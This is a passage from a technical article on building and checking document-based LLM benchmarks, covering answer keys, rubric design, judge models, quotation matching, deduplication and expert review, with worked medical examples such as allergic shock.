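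Experts preferred these queries to ones from a plain prompt in 88% of comparisons and preferred the plain-prompt queries in 2%. In comparisons with human-written queries, 78% were ties.

A builder can also filter out borrowed terms. When Ma and colleagues told the models to avoid concepts that the story did not support, the share of queries with such a concept fell from 33.5% to 20.7%. Generating many queries and picking the one with the fewest unsupported concepts eliminated the detected ones in 99 of 100 tasks. But their filter relied on dozens of human queries for each task, which few builders have. A judge model is a doubtful substitute, because the models they tried often classified specialist terms as common knowledge.

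Any rewriting can also change a question's meaning. "How soon must a pharmacy report a storage failure?" has one answer in a given set of rules, but "storage failure deadline" may have several, so the builder has to check the answer key again.

### Vague and unanswerable questions

Students will keep typing questions like "Timetable?", so a test of a student chatbot should include them. A good response might link to the main schedule page or ask which course the student is taking. If a student asks "What room is my exam in tomorrow?" (an invented example), a chatbot without access to live data should say that it can't answer and suggest where to look. Scoring criteria for these items have to give credit for a clarifying question, a refusal or a referral to a person, all of which would be wrong under an ordinary answer key.

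The easiest way to make an unanswerable question is to generate one from a page and then remove that page from the corpus. This tests whether a system detects that its evidence is missing, but the question will still be long, precise and in the faculty's terms. Unanswerable questions that people have asked are a better model for new ones.

The builder should report results on answerable and unanswerable questions separately. If half the questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses every question scores 50% overall, and so does one that answers all the answerable questions correctly and invents answers to the rest.

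### Keeping a small authentic set

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50–100 questions from intended users, or from people who resemble them, before releasing a system. A team can compare the length and topics of these questions with those of the generated set without needing answer keys. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a larger mix of real questions with minimal clean-up, expert questions on situations that users rarely raise, and generated questions to fill the gaps. About 65% of the set stays the same between rounds of testing so that scores remain comparable.

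*MixEval* (2024) collected questions that people had asked on the web and matched each with a similar question from an existing benchmark, which already had an answer key. This works for general knowledge, but a specialised field often has no benchmark to match against.

Once the authentic questions have answer keys, they can also serve as a coarse test. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If half of them have no source, as in Warsaw, the margin for the other 50 is about 11 points. Either margin is small enough to detect a 30-point fall in accuracy, but too large to choose between two similar systems.

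## Deriving answer keys and scoring criteria from the source

A question can't be scored without a key that specifies which answers earn marks. Document-based benchmarks mostly use three kinds of key. The table gives an invented example of each, based on the paragraph about vaccine refrigerators.

| Kind of key | Question | Key | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reference answer | What temperature should a vaccine refrigerator keep? | Between 2 °C and 8 °C | A judge model compares the answer with the key |
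| Multiple choice | The same question | The same range, beside three wrong ones | Software compares two letters |
| Scoring criteria | The fridge was at 11 °C this morning. What do I do with the stock? | Mark the stock, move it to a working refrigerator, ask the manufacturer | A judge model looks for each point |

### Short reference answers

Majurski and Matuszek have the generator model justify each answer it writes. They leave the justification out of the benchmark and ask for it only to discourage wrong answers.

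They then read 120 items that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had generated from free textbooks. The question and answer were fully accurate in 111 items, and the passage fully supported 104. At least seven accurate items therefore included material their passage didn't support, typically something true that the model had added from its training.

One of the nine rejected items shows how hard it can be to decide whether a key is wrong. The question asks what the protective film on stainless steel consists of, and the key gives chromium oxide. The textbook mentions only "an oxide layer", so the researchers marked the key incorrect as well as unsupported, but the film is chromium oxide. If the test is of chemistry, the builder could keep that part of the key and find a better source for it, whereas the key to a reading test should follow the passage.

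A short reference answer works best when a question has only one right answer, which is seldom true of advice. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations in China, has the doctor's original reply for each case but does not use it as the reference, because other replies may be just as appropriate. Instead, a model drafts scoring criteria from the reply, and physicians revise or remove any criteria that follow the reply too closely.

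### Wrong options that are also true

In a multiple-choice question, the passage supplies the right option but usually not the wrong ones, so the generator model has to make them up. This is easy when the answer is a date or a number, because if the key is right, any other value is wrong. Majurski and Matuszek include a question about the year in which French ships defended a fortress. The passage gives 1757, and the other options are 1755, 1756 and 1758.

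Most facts don't exclude one another like this. Suppose a passage recommends epinephrine (adrenaline) for allergic shock, and the model writes "Which drug do doctors use to treat allergic shock?" with hydrocortisone as a wrong option. Doctors also use hydrocortisone, so that option is correct too, even though the passage doesn't mention it. Checking the key against the passage won't reveal this problem, because the passage supports the key. Asking which drug doctors should give first would fix the question.

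Trying to make questions harder can increase this risk. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions to train models, includes a prompt for generating wrong options that are harder to tell from the correct one. The prompt forbids options identical or similar to the correct answer, but that rule would not exclude hydrocortisone.

A wrong option can also be too obviously wrong. If everyone can rule out one of four options, a guess succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a traditional rule that each wrong option should attract about 5% of examinees, except in very easy questions. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) tested Portuguese questions with students. Every wrong option attracted at least one student in 57.6% of the human-written questions, compared with 36.0%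 of those from the weakest generator.

The same trial used the rule that, among the most able respondents, more should choose the key than any other option. A question that fails this test may have another option that is also true. Applying the rule requires examinees, and most document-based benchmarks have none before release.

Newer models still have difficulty writing good wrong options. In *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, experts rated questions written by seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. The median ratings were 4 or 5 for clarity but only 2 or 3 for the wrong options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' wrong options resemble each other more than they resemble human-written ones, so combining several models may not help much.

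### Lists of scoring criteria

A list of criteria allows partial marks for an open answer and accepts any wording. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways it can fail. A factual error loses no marks if an essential criterion is missing, and a wrong answer can meet a criterion that is vague. For the warm refrigerator, "deals with the stock appropriately" would leave the judge model to decide what is appropriate. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judge models often marked coarse criteria as met by both good and bad answers.

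A prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark built on health records, addresses both failures. It requires three to six criteria that a judge can answer with yes or no, and exact values, such as a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL instead of "the creatinine value". For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. The generator model must also verify the reference answer before turning it into criteria.

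Models often choose the wrong scoring criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looks better, for instance because it is longer. Annotators wrote criteria from each instruction without seeing the answers, and the researchers compared these with criteria from five automatic methods. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, and the generated lists covered only 26–54% of the human criteria.

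One instruction is to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. Under the human criteria, an answer scores well if it asks for the rate. The generated criteria cover the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores well instead. Real users often leave out such information, so this fault in the generated criteria matters for any benchmark that includes their questions.

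In *RubricBench*, seven judge models chose the better answer 47–60% of the time with criteria they had written themselves and 73–85% of the time with human-written criteria. All seven did better with their own criteria than with none, although five of them improved by less than five points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites the gap between self-written and human-written criteria to argue that poor criteria do more harm than none, but the averages in *RubricBench* do not show this.

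### TestAgent's two stages

Those generated criteria came from the instruction alone. TestAgent adds examples and retrieved text, in two stages.

In the first stage, Wang and colleagues give the generator model three examples for each topic, each with a question, a good answer and a bad answer. The model summarizes the bad answers' shortcomings in one sentence, then writes "a brief list of criteria" for marking similar questions.

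For the disease topic, the brief list has 24 entries, starting with the disease's name and description and continuing through causes, symptoms, insurance status, cure probability, treatment costs and recommended recipes. Each disease record in TestAgent's knowledge base also has 24 fields. The paper does not print the three examples, but the good answers may well have repeated whole records. If so, the list describes the database more than it describes a good answer.

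In the second stage, the retriever searches for text relevant to the particular question, and the generator model uses that text to fill in the general criteria. For example, "Causes of illness" becomes a list of allergens. The prompt includes instructions to refine the criteria related to answering the question and ignore anything the retrieved text does not cover. In the paper's one full example, on allergic shock, all 24 criteria remained, including recommended recipes, for which the record contains only "None".

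### The formula and the scoring prompt

Wang and colleagues define the score of an answer $A$ under criteria $C$ as

$$S(C, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(c_i, A),$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria and $\mathbb{1}(c_i, A)$ is 1 if the answer correctly includes criterion $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. Every criterion has the same weight, and an answer either meets it or does not.

The scoring prompt works differently. It tells the judge model to set a maximum for each criterion, equal to the number of key pieces of information in it, and it allows decimals. The score is then closer to

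$$S' = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is its maximum. In the allergic-shock example, the description of the disease is worth two points and the other 23 criteria are worth one each, so the total is 25. The judge did not follow its own rule closely, because "common medications" lists seven drugs and is also worth one point.

At the end of that example, the target model has 6 out of 25 points, or 24%. That total includes two partial marks, 1.5 out of 2 for the description and 0.5 out of 1 for how the disease develops. If partly met criteria count as unmet, the published formula would give the same answers 4 out of 24, or 17%.

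### Emergency treatment, marked out of 25

The example starts with the question "What are the emergency treatment methods for allergic shock?" The target model's answer is to lay the patient flat, loosen tight clothing, give intravenous epinephrine immediately, monitor breathing and pulse, resuscitate if necessary and get the patient to hospital.

This answer earns 2 points out of 25, one for naming the disease and one for the treatment. It gets nothing for common medications, though epinephrine is on that list. It also misses the points for insurance status, cost, the chance of a cure and the recommended diet, none of which the question asked about. This distortion is an example of construct-irrelevant variance, which *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* defines as the systematic effect on scores of factors unrelated to what the test should measure.

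Three of the 24 criteria are directly relevant to the question: treatment methods, common medications, and the department to go to (emergency). By the judge's marks, the answer meets one of the three, or 33%. If it also gets credit for mentioning epinephrine and for advising the reader to call emergency services or go to hospital, it meets all three. The same answer can score 8%, 33% or 100%, depending on which criteria count and how strictly the judge applies them.

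Even the full score would be misleading, because the answer contains a mistake. According to the answer, epinephrine raises blood pressure by dilating blood vessels, but the drug does so largely by narrowing them. Guidelines also generally recommend injecting it into the thigh muscle first, since injection into a vein is riskier and needs specialist experience. The treatment criterion requires only immediate rescue on the spot, which is too vague to catch either problem.

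The disease record has no instructions for emergency treatment, so the retrieved text cannot support a good key for this question, even with the irrelevant criteria removed. The builder needs an emergency guideline or a different question.

### Do the criteria serve the whole conversation?

Wang and colleagues argue that the criteria should be broad because knowledge in a specialised field is connected. Their list covers follow-up questions as well as the first one, and they use it for the whole conversation. After each answer, a small network trained by reinforcement learning decides whether the generator model should ask a follow-up question or challenge the answer. Training rewards the network for choosing a follow-up after a large change in the score and a challenge when the score has not changed.

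The example allows a partial test of this defence.

| Turn | Question, shortened | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency treatment? | 2 |
| 2 | Causes? | 3 |
| 3 | How does it develop? | 3.5 |
| 4 | Are vascular spasms and neural reflexes the main mechanisms? | 3.5 |
| 5 | Symptoms? | 6 |
| 6 | What other physiological processes are involved? | 6 |

The list gives the questioner subjects to ask about, and the marks for causes and symptoms came after questions on them. But 18 of the 24 criteria had no marks at the end, and most of those 18 never came up in a question. Six turns are too few to cover 24 subjects one at a time. A target model could score higher by volunteering the price of treatment and a suggested diet to somebody who has asked for emergency help.

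It would be fairer to score only the criteria on the list that the questions covered. In this conversation, those are treatment, medications, causes, development and symptoms. The target model would score 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, and 4.5 if epinephrine counts as a medication, whereas the published method gives it 24%. Because the questions adapt to the answers, two target models can also get different questions, so their totals out of 25 will partly depend on which questions each was asked.

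Another weakness is that the formula cannot subtract points for a false statement. In the fourth turn, the target model agrees that vascular spasms and neural reflexes are among the main mechanisms of allergic shock, but the record describes an immune reaction involving the antibody IgE, which the model never mentions. The model keeps its half mark for this criterion.

The recommended diet, which includes eggs and sesame seeds, also creates a problem for the scoring criteria. In the second turn, the target model earns the mark for causes by correctly naming eggs as a common allergen. If a later question had asked about diet, the model would have earned credit for recommending eggs.

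It is also unclear which text the judge scored. In the paper's algorithm, the judge scores a running summary of all the answers so far. The summary printed after the second turn contains no causes, yet the judge awarded the point for causes. Either the judge received a different text from the printed summary, or it awarded a point that the summary does not support.

### What the expert ratings cover

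Wang and colleagues had human experts rate the criteria from 1 to 5. The criteria averaged 4.79 for completeness (coverage of the key aspects needed to answer the question) and 4.85 for logic (sound structure and reasoning).

Neither rating measures whether a criterion is necessary. A list with 24 headings will look complete, and irrelevant headings don't make it less complete. The experts also didn't separately rate whether the details were medically correct, so an expert could find a list logical without noticing the sesame seeds in its twentieth entry.

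The experts also checked the judge models' scores, recording 1 for each score they agreed with and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.974 for GPT-4o and 0.957 for DeepSeek-V3, both 2024 models. In the experiments, DeepSeek-V3 was also the generator model and one of the target models, so it marked answers, including its own, against criteria it had written.

Irrelevant criteria make high agreement easy, because anyone can see that an answer about epinephrine does not mention insurance. The paper doesn't specify whether the experts judged each criterion separately. If they did, an expert who disputed only the first-turn mark for common medications would still agree with 23 of the 24 marks, or 0.958. That is about the average agreement for DeepSeek-V3, although the disputed mark is one of the few that matter for the question. Agreement with a mark also shows only that the judge applied the criterion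 properly. An expert could accept a zero for "recommended diet" without thinking that the answer should cover diet.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure. Two physicians checked whether each of 292 generated criteria was accurate and relevant to its case, and approved 96% and 91% of them. They also marked the answers independently, without first seeing the judge model's marks. Agreement between the judge and the physicians reached an F1 of 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians. These figures are not directly comparable with TestAgent's, but the procedure makes disagreement easier to detect.

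### Fitting the criteria to the question

LiveMedBench also avoids much of what went wrong in the allergic-shock example. It takes real cases from online medical communities and turns verified physicians' advice into scoring criteria. A model first assigns each case a theme, such as emergency referral, and keeps only the advice that fits the theme. In the paper's example, the key for an emergency omits long-term dietary advice. Each case has about six criteria on average.

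Yan and colleagues give each criterion a weight $w_j$ from −10 to 10, with negative weights for errors. The score is

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\, x_j}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the answer matches criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a key for allergic shock gives 10 points for immediate epinephrine, 6 for getting emergency help and 4 for laying the patient flat, and takes off 6 for recommending a vein as the usual first route. (The key and its weights are invented.) TestAgent's first answer would score

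$$\frac{10 + 6 + 4 - 6}{20} = 0.70.$$

This result seems more sensible than either 8% or 100%, but it depends on the weights, which somebody has to justify. A penalty of 10, the largest the scheme allows, would have reduced the score to 0.50.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents summarise medical evidence, also uses penalties. It includes a simple check on its criteria, in which the judge model is given an empty answer that must fail every one. TestAgent's criterion "recommended recipes: None" might not pass this check, because an empty answer recommends no recipes and so arguably meets it.

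Retrieval can help choose the criteria as well as fill them in. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) retrieve medical evidence and split it into separate facts. In parallel, a model identifies what the person asking wants and which information is missing. The researchers then combine the facts with this analysis to produce criteria, and finally check for gaps and unsupported points.

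The generated lists covered 50.2% of the points in physicians' criteria for 254 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. GPT-4o, working from the question alone, covered 40.8%. Only 29% of the generated points appeared in the physicians' lists. Some of the others may be valid points that the physicians left out, but many are probably unnecessary.

Removing the step that works out what the user wants lowered coverage by 14.6 percentage points, while removing the step that splits the evidence into facts lowered it by 0.4. On a Chinese benchmark, the losses were 23.9 and 5.2 points. TestAgent has no separate step for the user's intent, and its allergic-shock criteria contain many retrieved facts that the user did not want.

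### Errors that no criterion anticipates

Even a relevant list of criteria covers only the mistakes its author thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by inserting one medical error into an answer and scoring the original and altered versions with the same criteria. They used 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment), on three medical benchmarks. In one case, a dose a hundred times too high left the score practically unchanged.

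Their measure is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of the three benchmarks, HealthBench, reached only 0.599, and ties were the most common result on all three. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and 80% of their reviews found that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The original answers came from OpenAI's o3 and may have contained errors of their own.

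Criteria written for each question did better than generic ones, at 0.61 against 0.54, but only if they included the specific fact the error had altered. Adding irrelevant criteria did not help. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, because a list of criteria can give the right dose of one drug but can't cover every other drug an answer might mention.

Another possible safeguard for a benchmark built from documents is to have a judge compare each claim in an answer with the corpus as well as the key. Farrow and colleagues tried a similar check, using web search, on 380 pairs that had tied. The method selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but without a separate check by experts, nobody knows how many of those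 flags were false alarms.

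## Checking each question before release

Some of the questions a model drafts will be faulty, and few builders can afford to have an expert read thousands of drafts. Builders usually run the cheapest checks first so that fewer questions reach the expensive ones. The table lists common checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | Invented quotations | Real quotations that do not support the answer |
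| Removing duplicates | Repeated questions | The same question in very different words |
| Round-trip retrieval | Questions too vague to lead back to their passage | Wrong answer keys |
| Judge model | Keys that the passage does not support | Anything the judge misunderstands |
| Answering without and with the source | Questions that need no source, keys that do not follow from it | Mistakes that the answering model shares with the generator |
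| Expert review | Wrong facts, second correct answers, pointless questions | Faults outside the sample the experts read |

An error in the source document itself can get past every check except the last.

### Matching quotations

An exact search for YourBench's supporting quotations would reject too many good items, because converting a PDF can split a word at the end of a line or change a dash. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a quotation matches the most similar stretch of a passage. An item's score is the average over its quotations:

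$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, \text{PartialRatio}(c_i, s_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of quotations, $c_i$ is a quotation and $s_j$ is a source passage. PartialRatio depends on how many characters must change to make the two texts identical. The threshold for keeping an item is 0.85.

A long quotation can reach that score with its meaning reversed. Suppose the source contains this (invented) rule:

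> After a storage failure of less than two hours, clinics do not need to report the incident to the health department.

The generator model copies the sentence but leaves out "not". Its quotation has 112 characters, and 108 of them match a source passage of the same length, so the score is about 0.96. The item passes, even if the question is whether a clinic has to report a 90-minute failure and the answer key is "yes". By the same arithmetic, a missing "not" makes a quotation fail only if the quotation is shorter than about 27 characters, or around five words. Changing "24 hours" to "48 hours" alters even fewer characters.

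Averaging the quotation scores can also let an invented quotation through. Any two English sentences share some letters in the same order, so an invented quotation might still score 0.45. If the item's three other quotations are exact, the average is 0.86 and the item passes. With almost no extra effort, a builder could instead require every quotation to pass on its own and demand an exact match for numbers and for words such as "not", "unless" and "except".

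String comparison cannot show whether a quotation supports the answer. An exact quotation of the 24-hour reporting rule, for example, would leave out the next passage, which allows pharmacies three days.

A more detailed evidence record also makes the comparison easier for people. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated questions about recent machine learning papers and stored a separate record for each piece of evidence. Each record lists the paper, the kind of source (such as a table, figure or passage), the quoted text or value, its location, and short strings to search for. Software checks that the evidence comes from a paper listed for the question and that distinctive text or values appear in the stored copy.

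One question is how much two methods improved robots' success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. For the first method, the record quotes a gain of 28% over twelve tasks. Anyone with the paper can find the sentence in seconds by searching for "twelve real-world manipulation tasks", one of the search strings in the record.

The labels in these records are less dependable than the quotations. Liu and colleagues label the robot question as figure-based, but every number in its answer appears in a sentence of an abstract or introduction. Another published example is labeled as table-based, but all four pieces of its evidence are sentences from abstracts. These items still pass the check because the quoted strings appear in the recorded locations. A model's score on "table questions" would then partly measure how well it reads abstracts.

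### Removing duplicates

Generator models repeat questions, especially when several models write from the same passages. Software can find most repeats by comparing the questions' embeddings. Shashidhar and colleagues group very similar questions, keep one from each group, and weight it in proportion to the group's size. They reason that a question which comes up often probably concerns something important, though it may also just be the easiest one to write.

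Questions with similar wording can have different answers. "How soon must a clinic report a storage failure?" and "How soon must a pharmacy report a storage failure?" differ by one word, so a filter that uses a similarity threshold may delete one of them. Comparing the answer keys as well as the questions prevents this.

Looking only for identical text is the opposite mistake. LitTraceQA's 4,978 questions contain no exact duplicates, but 918 sets of source papers are repeats. Many of those questions may ask different things about the same papers, but a search for identical wording can't distinguish them from reworded duplicates.

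Missed duplicates also make a test look more precise than it is. If a benchmark of 1,000 items contains 500 questions, each worded two ways, it may provide little more information than 500 items would. The real margin of error could then be about 1.4 times the margin calculated for 1,000 separate questions.

### Round-trip retrieval

In a round-trip check, software submits each question to a retriever and looks for the source passage among the top results. A question like "What are the symptoms of the disease described?" should fail because it fits hundreds of passages equally well. A question based on something the generator model learned in training, rather than on the passage, should also fail.

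The check also rejects good questions. A question from a nurse who found the vaccine fridge at 11 °C this morning may share few words with a textbook paragraph on refrigerators. Fensore and colleagues found that such differences in wording make the source much harder to find with a keyword search. A strict filter would therefore remove many of the questions that sound most like those of real users and keep those that copy the document's vocabulary. A question can also fail because another passage with the same answer ranks first.

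If a benchmark is meant to compare retrievers, keeping only the questions for which BM25 ranks the right passage first guarantees that BM25 will score 100%. It is safer to accept a question if the right passage appears anywhere in the top 20 results of two different retrievers, and to review any question that fails before deciding whether to delete it.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model can be given the passage, the question and the key, and used to check whether the passage supports each point of the key. This should catch the missing "not" if the judge is given the original passage and not just the quotation. It should also catch unsupported additions, like the incident log in the vaccine answer. It will still miss the pharmacies' three days unless the prompt includes the next passage.

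Ratings depend heavily on which model does the judging. For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers. They had four models rate the same 200 questions from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows two of these qualities.

| Judge | Answer correctness | Question clarity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.03 | 3.64 | 3.86 |
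| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.12 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.72 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.81 | 4.35 | 4.71 |

If a builder required an average of 4, these questions would fail with GPT-5.5 as the judge but pass easily with Qwen. The mean of the four averages is 4.29, although the paper's text gives 4.08.

No expert rated the 200 questions, so we don't know which judge was most accurate, although Xiao and colleagues take the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality. The two judges that gave the highest marks, Gemini and Qwen, also had some connection to the benchmark. A Gemini model wrote the questions, and the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. With only four judges, this may well be chance, but it is a reason to use a judge from another developer, as Wu and colleagues did for their questions from case reports.

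An average score is a poor guide to how well a judge would filter questions, because two judges can both average 4.1 and give low scores to different questions. A builder can measure a judge's accuracy by having experts label a few hundred questions and counting the judge's mistakes on them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 150 of 1,000 questions are flawed and the judge rejects 80% of the flawed questions and 10% of the sound ones. Then 30 flawed and 765 sound questions pass, so 3.8% of the remaining benchmark is flawed. If the judge rejects only 40% of the flawed questions, 10.5% of the remaining benchmark is flawed.

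### Answering without the source, then with it

Another way to test a question is to have models answer it closed-book and then open-book. The two results together are more informative than either alone.

| Without the passage | With the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The question depends on its source |
| Right | Right | The model knew or guessed the answer, or the question gives it away |
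| Wrong | Wrong | The question is hard, or the item is faulty |
| Right | Wrong | The first answer was luck, or the passage does not support the key |

Liu and colleagues used the closed-book half of this test to filter LitTraceQA. Three "challenger" models answered each question without the papers, and the researchers discarded questions the models could reliably answer. Of the 4,978 questions they kept, all three models were wrong on 3,080 and exactly one was right on 1,898. On the robot question, the challengers gave plausible but wrong figures for the first method's gain (about 25%, 11 points and 15.3%).

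A model may answer correctly without the source because it was trained on the paper, can work out the answer from general knowledge of the field, can infer it from the wording of the question, or guessed correctly. Liu and colleagues kept 3,029 multiple-choice questions. If each had four options and the three models guessed independently, the chance that all three would be wrong is $0.75^3$, or 42%, and the chance that exactly one would be right is the same. Exactly one model would then have answered correctly on about half the questions that survived the filter, or roughly 1,500, which is most of the 1,898. This is only a rough guide because real guesses are not independent (in one published example, all three models chose the same wrong option). Asking each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, would remove much of the luck.

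Whether to delete an item that models can answer closed-book depends on the purpose of the test. Such an item is a poor test of retrieval, but a test of knowledge like PubHealthBench requires models to answer without the source. Deleting the items that certain models know from a knowledge test would leave only the items they don't know, which would put them at a disadvantage against every other model.

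The filter can also raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Good models will tend to disagree with a wrong key, so the item looks hard and the filter keeps it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong keys, and the filter removes 60% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. The benchmark would then have 430 items, and the share with wrong keys would have risen from 5% to 11.6%. Items that every challenger got wrong therefore need more human attention than the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LitTraceQA still needs documented human quality control.

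The open-book half of the test helps separate hard questions from faulty ones. If a capable model has the passage and still does not give the keyed answer, the key may be wrong, the question ambiguous, or the passage insufficient. Manivannan and colleagues found faulty climate questions this way.

Open-book answering, where the model sees the source passage, is a weak check for a second correct answer. In the question about drugs for allergic shock, a model with the passage will choose epinephrine, and nobody will notice that hydrocortisone is also correct. If a closed-book model, which answers without the passage, picks hydrocortisone, that is a better hint that the question has two correct answers.

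### What expert review finds

Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 annotators review about 2,000 YourBench questions, with three ratings for each. The annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid. A question is valid if it is clear and answerable from the document, but its answer key can still be wrong.

About 96% of the questions from o3-mini were valid, compared with about 81% of those from Qwen2.5 32B (both models date from early 2025 or before). But the questions from o3-mini were much less varied, so choosing a generator only by its share of valid questions could produce a repetitive test.

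The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the ratings were yes-or-no votes and 85% of them were "yes", this means that two annotators agreed on about 78% of the questions, only slightly more than the 75% expected if both had voted "yes" at random 85% of the time. The same votes would score only about 0.15 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance more severely when one answer dominates. The annotators evidently agreed that most questions were fine, but they agreed much less about which ones were not. It is probably reasonable to use the 85% as an estimate for the whole set, but not to delete a particular question on one person's vote.

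Reviewing a sample also leaves flaws in the rest of the benchmark uncorrected. If 15% of a 2,000-item benchmark is flawed, experts who read a random tenth of it will find about 30 flawed items, and about 270 will remain. If 15% of all the questions that Shashidhar and colleagues released were invalid too, that would be over 22,000 questions.

If experts can't read every item, the builder can send them the ones on which the automatic checks disagree, such as a question that has a perfect quotation but that a model still answers wrongly open-book. The experts should also read a random sample of items that passed every check, because the builder can't otherwise estimate how many faults all the checks missed.

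### Questions written without retrieval

It is unclear whether retrieval leads to better questions, which makes all this checking harder to justify. In the closest studies for comparison, models wrote medical questions from their own knowledge, and newer models do this well.

The older evidence on question accuracy is poor. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of questions for training health professionals. Its literature search ended in November 2024. Across the four studies that measured accuracy, experts judged 73% of the questions correct (95% confidence interval 57% to 87%). All of those questions came from ChatGPT 3.5 or Bard, which were already outdated when the review appeared.

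ChatGPT 4 did about as well as human writers. On a ten-point scale, it scored 0.13 points lower on relevance, 0.03 lower on clarity and 0.10 lower on the quality of wrong options, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Riehm and colleagues rate the certainty of every result as very low, partly because few of the studies compared models with people. The review also includes a study of ChatPDF.com, a tool that works from an uploaded document, so it doesn't only cover models writing without sources.

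Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, tested five chat systems in March 2026. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers defined 60 tasks, each specifying a point of knowledge, a difficulty and a type of thinking to test, and every system wrote one question in Chinese for each task. The researchers did not turn on web search or supply documents. Two retina specialists then rated the 300 questions without knowing which system had written them.

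| System | Correct keys out of 60 | Usable without changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 60 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 | 60 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Max | 55 | 48 |
| Doubao | 55 | 48 |

Overall, 96% of the answer keys were correct. A system that got all 60 keys right could still have a true rate of 94%, so the top systems may still write a wrong key occasionally. The specialists' ratings agreed well, with reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.86.

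A format check would not have caught any of the 12 questions with wrong keys, because all 300 questions had the required format. Filtering by usability rating would not have removed them all either. Five of Qwen's questions had wrong keys, but the specialists rated only three of its questions "not recommended". At least two questions with wrong keys were therefore rated usable, either as they stood or after a minor revision, which may include correcting the key if someone notices the error.

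The rise from 73% to 96% cannot be attributed to better models alone, because the two studies also differed in subject and marking standards. Neither study had the same model write questions with and without a source, so they do not measure what retrieval adds. But they suggest that recent models rarely need a source passage to get the answer key right for questions on a well-documented disease.

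The case for retrieval is stronger for material a model does not know, such as a new regulation or an office's internal rules. Retrieval also makes checking easier. Before Qin and colleagues could mark any answer keys, retina specialists had to compile a reference standard from textbooks and guidelines, listing the expected answer and common mistakes for each of the 60 tasks. A generator model that works from a retrieved passage supplies part of that reference with every question.

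### When flawed items reverse a ranking

Flawed items add noise to scores and can change which model scores higher. Suppose that 15% of a benchmark's items are flawed and two target models score as follows (all figures are invented).

| Model | Valid items (85%) | Flawed items (15%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 75.5% |
| B | 78% | 70% | 76.8% |

The overall scores are weighted averages:

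$$A: \; 0.85 \times 80 + 0.15 \times 50 = 75.5$$

$$B: \; 0.85 \times 78 + 0.15 \times 70 = 76.8$$

Model A does better than model B on the questions without flaws, but B gets the higher overall score. This could happen if many of the flawed questions have wrong answer keys and B is closely related to the generator model. B would then tend to make the same mistakes as the generator and get marks for them, while A would lose marks for correct answers.

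With these gaps, A falls behind once more than 9.1% of the items are flawed. At 5.5%, the share Harris and colleagues estimated for PubHealthBench, A would still lead by about 0.8 points. If the two models did equally well on the flawed items, A would stay ahead at any share below 100%, though with 15% flawed its lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.7. The effect on the ranking therefore depends on both how many items are flawed and whether the flaws favor one model. Shashidhar and colleagues' generated questions ranked models in the same order as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so flaws at about this rate do not always change a ranking.

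A builder who mainly wants to know which of two models is better can save most of the experts' time by having them read only the items on which the models' marks differ. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. The experts read the answers without being told which model gave which.

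## What a trail to the source lets others verify

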